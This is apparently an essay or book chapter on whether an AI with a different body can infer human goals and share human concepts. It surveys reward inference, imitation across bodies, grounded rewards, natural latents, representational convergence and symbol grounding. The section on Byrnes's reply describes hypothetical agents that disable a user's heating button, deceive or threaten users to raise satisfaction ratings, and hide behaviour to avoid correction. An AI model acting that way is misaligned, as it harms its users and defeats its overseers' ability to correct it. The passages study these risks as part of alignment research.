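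2. A short program can also turn the behaviour into an absurd pair. One such pair is a person who wants nothing and acts by reflex. Another is a person who gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does at each moment, and 0 for anything else.
3. These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
4. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program. So a person who competently pursues her goals is about as simple as one who wants the exact opposite and always chooses what she likes least.

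A machine that is wrong about the reward function can lose a lot of value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the value a machine loses by not acting in the best way. Whatever the machine does, there is some possible reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret. If human behaviour doesn't rule out any reward functions, the machine can't use it to rule out this one.

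The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to languages in which simple operations, such as adding the minus sign, take only a short program. They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with evidence about human irrationality. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true description of a person would have to include many such details.

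If the result holds, it is puzzling that people can infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a sensible choice. An example would be that people usually choose something close to what is best for them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will let a machine infer the rest. They mention an early attempt in which a program first assumes that a person is roughly rational, then adapts its model of the planner to the person's systematic errors.

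Even if people get these assumptions from their bodies and brains, a machine that lacks both isn't necessarily at a disadvantage, because the theorem doesn't restrict where the assumptions come from. A programmer could write them in. A robot with a perfect human body would face the same ambiguity unless the body somehow supplied the assumptions. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, since speech is also behaviour. If Ravi says he prefers A, the machine has to assume, usually safely, that he knows his own taste and isn't lying. The theorem is therefore a problem for the view that enough data about human behaviour will by itself settle what people want.

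### Watching a different body

A machine that learns by watching people also has to relate their bodies to its own. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn point out in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* that calling something imitation assumes a mapping between the demonstrator and the imitator. The mapping is obvious between two people of similar build, because one person's left hand corresponds to the other's. But if a robot with a single gripper watches a woman open a jar, nothing on the robot corresponds to her second hand.

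A robot that watches a woman twist the lid of a jar can try to match her movements, the positions she passes through, or the effect on the jar. Matching the effect requires the least similarity between their bodies and comes closest to inferring her goal. For example, the robot might clamp the jar in a vice and turn the lid. It would still be wrong about her goal if she was only checking that the lid was tight.

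The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) treats transfer between robots similarly. The objective can stay fixed while the body, sensors and available movements change. Different bodies often need entirely different strategies for the same task, and the survey describes transfer without further training as extremely difficult.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demo-JEPA*, tested whether a robot arm does better when it infers the state that a demonstrator is trying to bring about than when it relies on learned actions or skills. Their system works as follows:

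1. It receives two frames from a video of another robot arm doing a task, one of them slightly later than the other, and a current image from its own camera.
2. A neural network predicts what its own situation should look like after the corresponding step. The prediction isn't a picture but a list of numbers that summarises the scene.
3. A second network predicts the result of possible movements of its own arm. The system searches for a sequence of movements whose predicted result is close to the target.
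4. It makes the movements and checks the result. It goes on to the next part of the video only when it is close enough to the target.

The demonstrator was a Sawyer arm in simulation and a UR5e arm in the physical tests, and the learner was always a Franka arm. He and colleagues compared the system with VPP, which relies on a model trained to predict video, and XSkill, which matches visual input to a set of learned skills. The table shows the average success rates.

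| | Familiar tasks, simulated | New tasks, simulated | Familiar tasks, physical | New tasks, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPP | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| XSkill | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Demo-JEPA | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Demo-JEPA was the worst of the three on familiar tasks but by far the best on new ones, such as closing a laptop or putting rubbish in a bin. Translating the target from one arm to the other was essential, because a version of the planner that aimed directly at the state in the demonstrator's video failed at every task. When given the correct future states for its own arm, which it wouldn't have in real use, the planner succeeded in 42% of attempts at new simulated tasks. It did nearly as well with the inferred targets, at 36%.

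The experiment supports the idea that a learner can infer a goal from the behaviour of a body that isn't its own. However, both bodies were robot arms, and the system had trained on matched recordings of them. The goals were also visible arrangements of objects, which don't show why someone wants them that way. For example, a photograph can show that a drawer is shut, but not that someone wanted it shut to keep a toddler away from the knives.

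Human bodies are a harder test. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded people doing household tasks, using cameras on their heads and wrists, and tracked their hands in three dimensions. They then trained a robot-control model on these recordings and robot data together. The robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human recordings showed anyone sorting them by colour. With robot data alone, the robot placed the eggs more or less at random and got 57% right. Adding about five hours of human egg-sorting raised this to 78%. With human recordings, its success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen also rose, from 32% to 71%.

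The human recordings were little or no help to models first trained on only a narrow range of robot tasks or none. Kareer and colleagues found that broader robot training led a model to represent human and robot movements in increasingly similar ways, though this leaves open the larger question of whether a machine would form the same concepts as people. But the robot learned to predict movements rather than to infer a reward. It picked up a rule for sorting eggs by watching a very different body, but it might not know what to do if the brown carton were full.

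### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They object to the common practice of having an expert rate a system's answer before anyone has acted on it. If the expert rejects a good but unfamiliar exercise plan, for instance, the system learns never to suggest it. A system trained this way can't discover anything that its raters fail to appreciate.

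Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from what they call grounded rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. People's reports also count if they describe a consequence, such as how tasty a cake was or how much a headache hurts after they take a tablet. On this view, a system wouldn't need to taste cake to learn which recipes people enjoy.

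Silver and Sutton also sketch a way to fit the reward to each user. A neural network would take in the system's interactions with the user and the environment and output the reward. If the user said "improve my fitness", the reward might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count. Her reports of how satisfied she was could then be used to adjust the network. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning this way.

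The proposal would be a great improvement for Anna's heating. A wristband could measure her skin temperature, and she could say whether she was comfortable. The program would soon learn that she wants to feel warm. Measurements might even correct people's beliefs about themselves. For example, a man might believe that a drink helps him sleep, while his wristband records that he wakes at three in the morning every time he has one.

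Silver and Sutton cite as a success AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software. The software could check for exactly what the program's designers wanted, a valid formal proof. Human goals are more difficult because no instrument checks whether a person has got what she wanted. Heart rate, sleep and steps are only signs of fitness, and a woman may want to be fit so that she can carry her granddaughter upstairs, which those signs don't directly measure.

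In a reply, Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that future systems will probably gain superhuman abilities mostly from experience. But he disputes the claim that the proposed rewards would make such systems do what their users want. A very capable agent rewarded for fitness measurements might force its user to exercise forever. In Anna's flat, a program that loses a point for each press could score very well by disabling the button.

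Byrnes doesn't think that adjusting the reward to the user solves this. The proposal is described only briefly, but he tentatively reads it as a system that chooses how much weight to give each of perhaps a hundred signals. If every possible set of weights would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing among them cleverly doesn't help. User satisfaction has the same weakness as the other signals, since an agent could raise reported satisfaction by deceiving or threatening the user.

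He also expects agents that learn by observing people to understand human goals without caring about them. An agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns what he wants and how queues work, but it may use this knowledge only to get ice cream for itself. Most people have social instincts that make them care about others and want to fit in, but a reinforcement learning agent would have such instincts only if its training produced them.

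Byrnes's reply therefore leaves intact most of the case that an agent can learn to understand human goals from grounded rewards. An agent that wanted to manipulate Anna's comfort ratings would have good reason to learn exactly what makes her comfortable. Byrnes's argument is about whether the agent would care about her comfort, which Silver and Sutton address only thinly in their sketch.

Byrnes's claim that every combination of signals would be dangerous is less secure, because he supports it with examples and general reasoning rather than a proof. Developers routinely notice bad behaviour, change the reward and train again. One could argue that they can penalise cheating just as they reward correct answers. Byrnes accepts that this works now and will for some time, but he expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide its behaviour. Whether he is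 right depends largely on whether developers can detect and change an agent's motives before then.

Agents also don't necessarily come to want what earns them reward. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug. The drug would produce a great deal of reward in the brain, but they have learned to value other things and don't want to lose them. So even a perfect reward for Anna's comfort might produce an agent that values something else, such as a high reading on her wristband. Byrnes thinks a workable combination of reward and training environment probably exists, perhaps one that makes compassion rewarding in itself, as something in the human brain seems to do. He says nobody yet knows how that part of the brain works.

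### Starting from human text

Byrnes worries about agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, but language models get much of theirs from pretraining, when they learn to predict text before receiving any reward. Pretraining affects both what a model knows about goals and how it tends to behave.

Human text affects a learner's knowledge much like a change in its starting probabilities. Suppose a million possible goals fit the rewards a learner has received, and it considers them equally likely. It needs about 20 yes-or-no answers to find the right one, because each answer can rule out half of the remaining goals. If human text has already led it to give the right goal a probability of one in ten, three or four answers are enough. A language model that took over Anna's heating would probably consider from the start that she might want to feel warm, because people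 often write about being cold and almost never about loving 21°C air. It would also have read that fever makes people shiver.

Pretraining may also supply some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. Novels, diaries and advice columns often distinguish what people wanted from what they did by mistake. The sentence "He took the wrong coat", for example, attributes both a goal and an error to someone. A model trained on millions of such remarks can learn to make similar judgements, which spares its developers from writing down every assumption themselves. They still have to assume that the judgements in the text are mostly right, so this doesn't refute the theorem.

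Byrnes notes that a language model trained on something Ahmed wrote becomes more likely to write such things itself, whereas an agent trained by reward that sees Ahmed queue learns a fact about him. The language model therefore picks up people's habits of speech, including polite and considerate ones, without being rewarded for them. For this reason, Byrnes regards the kind behaviour of 2025's language models as some evidence that they are harmless, though with several reservations.

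Reinforcement learning then changes these habits, and a common version of the training makes it possible to calculate by how much. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its pretrained behaviour. The best result under this rule gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability after pretraining) × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model in charge of Anna's heating can either ask her whether she is cold or disable the button. After pretraining, it asks with a probability of 0.9 and disables the button with a probability of 0.1. If both responses earn the same reward, these probabilities stay the same, so human habits decide a case that the reward leaves open. An agent trained from scratch would have no such preference. But if disabling the button earns 3 points more and β is 1, its probability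 rises from 0.1 to 0.69.

Human text is therefore most useful where two goals earn the same reward, and it offers limited protection where the wrong goal earns more. Another drawback, Silver and Sutton argue, is that a system trained on human thought inherits human errors. They suggest that a model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. A system could inherit errors about goals in the same way. For a long time, many doctors believed that newborn babies hardly felt pain, and a model that had read only those doctors would have misjudged what a crying baby needed.

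Text also describes people in general better than it describes any one person. A model may predict from text that most people with a fever want to be warmer, but Anna might be one of those who throw off the blankets. The model would still have to get an answer from her or observe what she does.

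## Would a machine with a different body form the same concepts as people?

When a learner's data fit several goals, its concepts determine which goal it applies to new cases. Suppose a care home trains a robot on a thousand incidents that staff have labelled "harm" or "no harm". Every harmful incident, such as a burn, a fall or a trapped finger, damaged a resident's body, and the resident minded it. The harmless incidents caused no bodily damage, and no one minded them. The labels therefore fit two concepts of harm equally well: damage to the body, and anything the person minds.

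A robot that understood harm only as physical injury would judge some situations differently from people. While washing George, who is 84, it might leave the bathroom door open to save time. This injures nobody, but he would be mortified if a visitor walked past. The robot would also count a blood test as harm because it punctures his skin, even though he asked for it.

A common way to model the learner's choice is to give each concept a starting probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of its shortest description in the learner's internal language. Suppose a person needs 5 bits to describe "he minds it", because minding things is familiar, and 12 bits to describe tissue damage. The person then favours the first concept by 2⁷, or 128 to 1. For a robot with pressure sensors and no feelings, the lengths might be reversed, so it would favour bodily damage by 128 to 1.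 The thousand incidents change neither ratio, just like Anna's thousand presses of the heating button.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the theorem about irrational agents, works on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". He discusses it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). How serious the problem is depends on whether a machine's concepts would differ from ours.

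### Concepts as tools

One reason to expect a difference is that different concepts are useful to different learners. Sotala (2015), in *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, describes concepts as tools for getting rewards. On his account, evolution gave animals one system that registers rewards, such as food when they are hungry, and another that learns how to get more of them. The learning system works better when it groups situations by what the animal can gain from acting in them. A hungry person groups apples with bread, though they look nothing alike, and anyone who can climb groups ladders with stairs. A robot that runs on electricity and moves on wheels would have no use for either grouping.

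Sotala's evidence comes from a DeepMind program that learned to play the video game Space Invaders. Researchers mapped how the program represented different moments in the game. Moments with similar expected scores were close together on the map even if they looked different on the screen, and moments that looked alike were far apart if their expected scores differed.

That program learned everything from reward, though. Sotala adds that people also seem to build models of their surroundings automatically, and a language model learns mostly by predicting text. His argument therefore applies best to agents trained from scratch with reinforcement learning.

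Needs also affect how a learner extends an old concept to new cases. *The Problem of Alien Concepts* (Sotala, 2015) gives the example of land ownership. Before aircraft, hardly anyone had to decide how far up a person's land went. Courts and legislatures eventually limited ownership to a certain height. Sotala guesses that they relied on values people already had: a high-flying plane does the landowner no harm, and flying would be impractical if pilots needed permission from everyone below. A machine that had learned the same property law but saw no value in travel could just as consistently have extended ownership upwards without limit.

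But needs can also keep a concept stable. In some theories of quantum physics, location isn't a basic feature of the world. A physicist who learns this still needs the concept of location to avoid falling from a sixth-floor window and to find her lunch when she's hungry. Sotala hopes that designers could keep a machine's concepts stable in a similar way, by defining its rewards in terms of its old picture of the world, but he hasn't worked out exactly how.

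### Concepts that depend on their owner

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect differences, in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a post in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth tries to identify where the two disagree. Yudkowsky wouldn't be surprised if an AI system had a recognisable concept of an electron, because electrons help predict the natural world. He expects less similarity in concepts about possible actions, and least in concepts that partly describe the thinker.

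Yudkowsky argues that a machine may have no concept of "easy to understand", because "easiness isn't in the environment" and the machine has nothing like effort. How easy a textbook is depends on the reader's mind, though people might talk as if easiness belonged to the book. The machine might instead sort problems by which of seven methods work on them. Yudkowsky concedes that the human concept may be general enough for the machine to have some equivalent. This is milder than his earlier statement, which Wentworth quotes, that an AI system would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

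The argument matters for goals because Yudkowsky thinks human values are full of such concepts. Another contributor to the discussion points out that much of what people want for its own sake is an emotional or bodily state, such as being happy or free of pain. By contrast, a robot whose only goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world needs almost no concepts about itself.

But even a machine without human feelings has people in its environment. One participant replies that anyone could spell out "easy to understand" as a set of facts about the speaker. Another argues that a system that has to predict people will probably represent their values explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. The system may even need a concept of what they are trying and failing to say. For example, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps in predicting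 the mistakes students will make.

A machine can have a concept of what people find easy without finding anything easy itself, but its description of that concept may be long. A person can often judge whether a paragraph is easy by reading it, whereas the machine needs a model of human memory, vocabulary and attention. If a wrong concept fits the same data and has a shorter description, the machine will tend to favour it.

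Wentworth considers the extreme case, in which a faithful description of a human concept is too long for the machine to hold. Even an instruction to "do what I mean" would then fail. One commenter objects that such a machine couldn't understand our science books either, so it would have to rediscover physics by slow experiment. This is a good objection to the idea that a machine would share none of our concepts, but a machine could understand every physics textbook and still misunderstand embarrassment.

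### When two minds must share a concept

Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate well, and he gives only about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point. He bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world itself favours certain concepts, so very different minds will tend to arrive at them.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a condition under which one mind can be sure that another's concepts contain its own. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes, such as the temperature of a gas. Call the latent Λ, and let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as the detailed states of two separate portions of the gas. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two requirements:

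- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know the temperature, learning about one portion of the gas gives you no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. You can work out the temperature from either portion alone.

Suppose a person uses temperature as a latent, and a machine makes the same predictions about the two portions but explains them with some latent of its own. The machine's latent must also meet the mediation requirement. Wentworth and Lorell prove that it then determines the temperature:

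1. By mediation, any information that the two portions share must be contained in the machine's latent.
2. By redundancy, each portion alone is enough to fix the temperature, so the temperature is information that they share.
3. Therefore the machine's latent contains the temperature.

They also prove that only natural latents carry this guarantee. The machine could use the complete state of either the first portion or the second as its latent. A concept recoverable from every permitted latent must therefore be recoverable from each portion alone, which is the redundancy requirement.

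The proof doesn't mention bodies, but it assumes that the person and the machine make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two parts. Some parts of the world have no natural latent between them. Even where the machine's latent contains the human concept, someone still has to find the concept within that latent.

Feelings often fail the redundancy requirement. Suppose a nurse wants to know whether George is embarrassed and starts with even odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. She has two clues, his face and his words. If either clue alone is right 99% of the time, it leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. The theorem then guarantees that if the machine's latent fully explains the link between the clues, it leaves at most twice that, or 0.16 bits. But George hides his feelings, so suppose each clue is right only 80% of the time. Each then leaves 0.72 bits, and the limit rises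 to 1.44 bits. That is more than the 1 bit she started with, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the latent contains any information about whether George is embarrassed.

A lasting preference can be closer to a natural latent than a momentary feeling is. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a thousand rolls of a biased die work better when grouped into two batches of five hundred, because either batch gives a good estimate of the bias. Similarly, George's behaviour in spring and in autumn might each show that he hates being seen undressed. If nothing else connects the two seasons, that preference is close to a natural latent. The theorem therefore gives more reason to expect a machine to share our concepts of what people generally want than of what they feel at a given moment.

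### What separately trained models have in common

The theorem shows what must happen under certain conditions, but researchers can also look inside existing models to see what they have in common. A neural network represents each word or picture as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The individual numbers mean nothing outside that network, so researchers compare the relations between them:

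1. They choose a set of things, such as a cup, a mug and a lorry.
2. Within each model, they calculate how similar the embeddings of each pair are.
3. They check whether the pairs that are most alike in one model are also the most alike in the other.

Suppose a language model gives cup and mug a similarity of 0.9, mug and lorry 0.3, and cup and lorry 0.2, while a vision model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the same pairs. Both models rank the pairs in the same order, though the numbers differ.

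*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews many such comparisons. The hypothesis is that embeddings from different languages, and from text, images, sound and brain recordings, share a common structure. In one experiment it describes, Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model's embeddings to a language model's without any examples of which picture went with which word. The program then labelled photographs from a standard set of ten categories correctly 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Without examples, it could beat guessing only if the relations between the pictures resembled the relations between the words.

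Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed a stronger claim in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

Researchers also disagree about how much the models converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. To correct for this, they shuffled the items, so that one model's representation of a cup might be compared with the other's representation of a lorry, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure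 disappeared. The models' nearest neighbours for each item still matched significantly, but the distances between those neighbours did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same kind of test and also corrects for the practice of comparing many layers of two networks and reporting only the best match.

A model's training objective also affects how it represents things. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) analyses a simplified case mathematically and finds that two learners with different objectives rank distances in the same order but differ in their geometry. This gives some support to Sotala's view that purposes shape concepts, but both objectives are variants of one training method and differ far less than a person's hunger differs from a machine's low battery.

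None of these scores measures where a model draws the boundary of a concept. Two systems could agree that washing George with the door open is more like washing him with the door shut than like dropping him, but disagree about whether leaving the door open counts as harm. The scores also don't show whether a system acts on the distinctions it represents.

The comparisons also can't show what a machine would learn without people, because people took the photographs and wrote the text. Sotala raises this objection to word embeddings, which reflect relations like the one between "king" and "queen" because people's sentences do. Ramidi and Scharp note that the embedding of "dragon" is close to those of words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese. Dragons don't exist, so this agreement can't come from observing them. Ramidi and Scharp take this as evidence against the Platonic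 hypothesis and leave open whether the common structure depends on human brains, conditions on Earth or the training methods.

A machine that has to understand people, however, benefits from learning human concepts from human data. George understands his embarrassment through his own concepts, and the machine would have to learn them even if it had discovered a more accurate way of dividing up reality.

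### A cup, a tired man and a question of dignity

Concepts of ordinary objects should be the easiest for a machine with a different body to share with people. You can recognise a cup from the left or the right, so it comes close to meeting the redundancy requirement, and any machine that handles cups has to predict how they behave. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements from people and two AI models about which of several objects was the odd one out. The structure of the models' judgements about 1,854 objects aligned strongly with that of the people's judgements.

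People classify some objects by what they do with them. A tree stump can be a seat because a person's knees bend at the right height. A wheeled robot that learned only from its own movements might group stumps with bollards, and stairs with walls, because they all block its path. Reading a few stories about picnics would probably teach it that people sit on stumps.

Concepts of feelings fit Yudkowsky's argument better. Ramidi and Scharp describe John Locke's experiment in which a person warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in water at room temperature. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. "Hot" in this sense isn't a property of the water, and a machine with only a thermometer would have no reason to invent the concept. But a machine that also knew which hand had been warmed and which cooled could predict what the person would say.

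A machine with a different body might form a different concept of tiredness. One participant in a discussion with Yudkowsky suggests that where a person thinks of a task as needing willpower, a machine might think of it as needing electrical power or computing time. If the machine modeled tiredness on its own battery, it would expect a person to be fully restored after eight hours in bed. But people sometimes sleep for ten hours and wake up exhausted, so the machine would do better to learn the concept from tired people.

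A program that can't smell can still learn a good deal from chemistry about what things smell like to people, though it also misses a good deal. Kumar and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp also review, trained a program to predict from a molecule's chemistry whether people would use words such as "citrus" or "woody" for its smell. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, it scored between 0.7 and 0.8.

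Dignity is the hardest of these concepts because it involves a standard as well as a feeling. George may feel no embarrassment because of his dementia, but his daughter may still think that an open door violates his dignity. A retired miner who spent years in communal showers might not care who sees him, but object strongly if a young carer calls him "sweetie". *The AI is the model*, an essay on learning human values, argues that no single level of abstraction is the correct one for describing what people want, which seems especially true of dignity.

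People also disagree about whose concept is right. The discussion under Wentworth's post lists "marriage" and "apple" as concepts that don't depend on how the thinker works. One commenter objects that after a couple gets a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say they were never married while others say they were. In such cases there is no single human concept for a machine to share, and it can at best learn whose concept applies and where people differ.

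New technology makes this worse. Suppose the robot washes George with the door shut, but it has a camera. Has anyone seen him undressed? Half of the care home's residents may say yes and half no, even if they agreed about every case involving a human carer. Their past judgements about dignity don't settle the question, much as the old law of land ownership didn't settle how to treat aircraft flying overhead.

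### Learning a stranger's values

People have different brains and grow up in different cultures, yet they can learn one another's values. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker, who is from Korea, starts by imagining how to align the values of two people from different cultures, each with their own vocabulary and concepts. If a newcomer to Korea can learn what counts as rude there, one could argue that a machine can too.

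A participant asked Yudkowsky whether two random people would also misunderstand each other disastrously. Another participant answered that human brains share more or less the same architecture. A newcomer to Korea who has never bowed to an elder still knows what it is to feel slighted, so she only has to learn what causes that feeling there. A machine may have to learn about the feeling as well as its causes. People who agree on everyday cases can also reach very different conclusions about unusual ones, so everyday agreement is weak evidence that they share exactly the same concept.

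This answer shows that a machine starts with a disadvantage, but not how large it is. The newcomer learns mostly by talking to people, and would do much worse if she could only watch them through a window. A language model has read far more conversation than she will ever hear. It can also ask George questions before it acts. If it can think of several plausible meanings of "harm", it can look for a case where they differ, such as the open door, and ask him about that. This works well for doors, which he knows about, but less well for questions he has never considered, such as whether he minds the camera, because he may answer quickly and later take it back.

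## Does meaningful thought require senses?

Asking George what he minds helps only if his answer means something to the machine. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that it could, because a machine without senses has nothing to connect his words to. Applied to a simple goal, wanting a drink, their argument runs:

1. To understand that someone wants a drink, a system needs meaningful concepts, such as thirst and water.
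2. Concepts get their meaning only through sensory contact with the world.
3. The system has no such contact.
4. So it doesn't understand that the person wants a drink.

"Grounding" is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. Researchers disagree about whether text can supply it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

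Few people dispute that understanding needs meaningful concepts, but it isn't obvious what "meaningful" adds. Suppose a system can tell that a man who has just vomited wants sips of water rather than a pint, and it judges many other unfamiliar cases equally well. By the definition used so far, it understands what thirsty people want. Anyone who still calls its concept of thirst meaningless must be asking for something besides good judgement, such as the feeling of thirst.

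### The dictionary and the Chinese room

The idea that concepts get their meaning through the senses is old, but its best-known application to computers is Stevan Harnad's 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more words the learner doesn't understand. People have deciphered ancient languages in similar conditions, but Harnad points out that they already had a first language and experience of the world. In his harder version, the learner has to acquire a first language from the dictionary alone. Harnad thinks nobody could do this, and that a computer that only manipulates symbols faces the same task.

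Harnad's proposed solution builds meaning up from the senses. A child who sees many horses stores something like copies of how they look, which let her tell one horse from another. She also learns which features distinguish horses from donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once she has some names, she can learn others from words alone, for example that a pony is a small horse. So even on Harnad's view, a person can learn a concept without sensing an example of it, if she can build it from concepts that are connected to her senses.

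A language model is a neural network that doesn't follow explicit rules for combining symbols, so it isn't a symbol system in Harnad's 1990 sense. Harnad even thought neural networks might be good at connecting names to sensory input. But a network that receives only words still seems to lack that connection. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes the sceptical view that a system doesn't represent the meanings of its symbols if its representations connect to one another statistically but not to anything physical or experienced.

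Philosophers now call this the vector grounding problem, after the lists of numbers that networks use in place of symbols. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière deny that it merely repeats the old problem. They distinguish reference to things in the world from connections to sensing and movement, to other representations, to communication and to knowledge. A system might have some of these without the others.

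Harnad's problem draws heavily on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines carrying out a computer program by hand. He receives strings of Chinese characters, manipulates them by their shapes alone, and returns replies that nobody could distinguish from a Chinese speaker's. He would still understand no Chinese, so he concludes that a computer running the program wouldn't either. Harnad compares the symbols in the room to those in a book, which have meaning only because readers supply it.

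One could object that Searle does only the processor's job, and that the whole system might understand something its processor doesn't. Even if Searle's argument succeeds, it applies only to some machines. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad says it works against a chatbot, because a person could execute the same program, but fails against a robot, because Searle couldn't become a thing that senses and moves just by following its program. Harnad still denies that language models understand. He thinks they rely on verbal connections between words, which depend on the sensory contact that the people who wrote the text had with the world.

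### An octopus on the cable

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about learning from text alone, and Cappelen and Dever quote its central passage. Two English speakers send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. It starts with no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how one speaker will answer the other. It has never seen the things they write about, so if someone showed it several objects, it couldn't pick out the one a word refers to.

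If one of the speakers writes that she is parched, the octopus might correctly predict the reply "Have some water, but drink it slowly." But it couldn't choose between a bottle of water and a bottle of ink. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

Cappelen and Dever object that people also fail this test of choosing the right object. A speaker can be completely wrong about who the logician Kurt Gödel was and still refer to him. Plenty of people ask for paracetamol without being able to tell it from aspirin by sight. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a speaker's words are meaningless.

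The octopus also has much less to learn from than a language model, which is trained on many descriptions of water and ink. If someone described the two bottles in words, one holding a clear liquid and the other a black liquid that stains, the model could choose the right one for a thirsty person. It fails with real bottles partly because it cannot take them as input. The person may go without a drink as a result, but this failure is different from not knowing what she wants.

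Cappelen and Dever would prefer to ignore both the octopus and the Chinese room. They argue that a few theorists' reactions to strange thought experiments count for little against the experience of hundreds of millions of users, who have found in billions of exchanges that ChatGPT understands their questions. This argument is weaker when the question is whether an AI understands human goals. A lonely man may feel that a chatbot understands him because it writes warmly, even if it gives him bad advice. The accuracy of its judgements about him is better evidence of understanding than his feelings about them.

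### A mind with no senses at all

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues against the claim that thought requires the senses. He considers a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental images.

An eleventh-century ancestor of this idea is the floating man of Avicenna, the Persian philosopher also known as Ibn Sina. God creates a man fully formed in mid-air, with his sight covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna holds that the man would still be sure that he existed. Chalmers notes that he isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has working eyes and skin that he just isn't using. No actual person is known to be one, and Chalmers thinks a human born without any working senses would very likely never learn to think. His argument is about what is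 possible for any mind:

1. We can coherently imagine an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.
2. If we can coherently imagine something, it is possible unless we find a reason to think otherwise.
3. The available reasons are too weak. For example, there is good evidence that some human concepts are partly sensory, but not that all are.
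4. So thought without senses is possible.

The argument is vulnerable at step 2, since thinking might turn out to have a hidden ingredient that depends on the senses, just as water turned out to contain hydrogen even though people could once imagine it without any. Chalmers replies that a being that lacked the ingredient but met every other condition for thinking would be "schminking", and that schminking would be about as good as thinking. That seems right for anyone who needs help from a machine, since a patient who wanted a drink wouldn't care whether the machine that brought it was thinking or schminking.

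A pure thinker could think about more than arithmetic. It could think "I think, therefore I am", or that something causes its thoughts, or that another thinker exists. It could use the concepts of truth, chance and a law of nature, and speculate about quantities that vary together. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science of them.

Chalmers concedes that a thinker without senses couldn't fully possess the concepts of red, loud or painful. It would also have at best an incomplete grasp of walking and dancing, and perhaps only a mathematical concept of space. It couldn't think about Barack Obama or water in the usual way either, because that arguably requires some connection with them.

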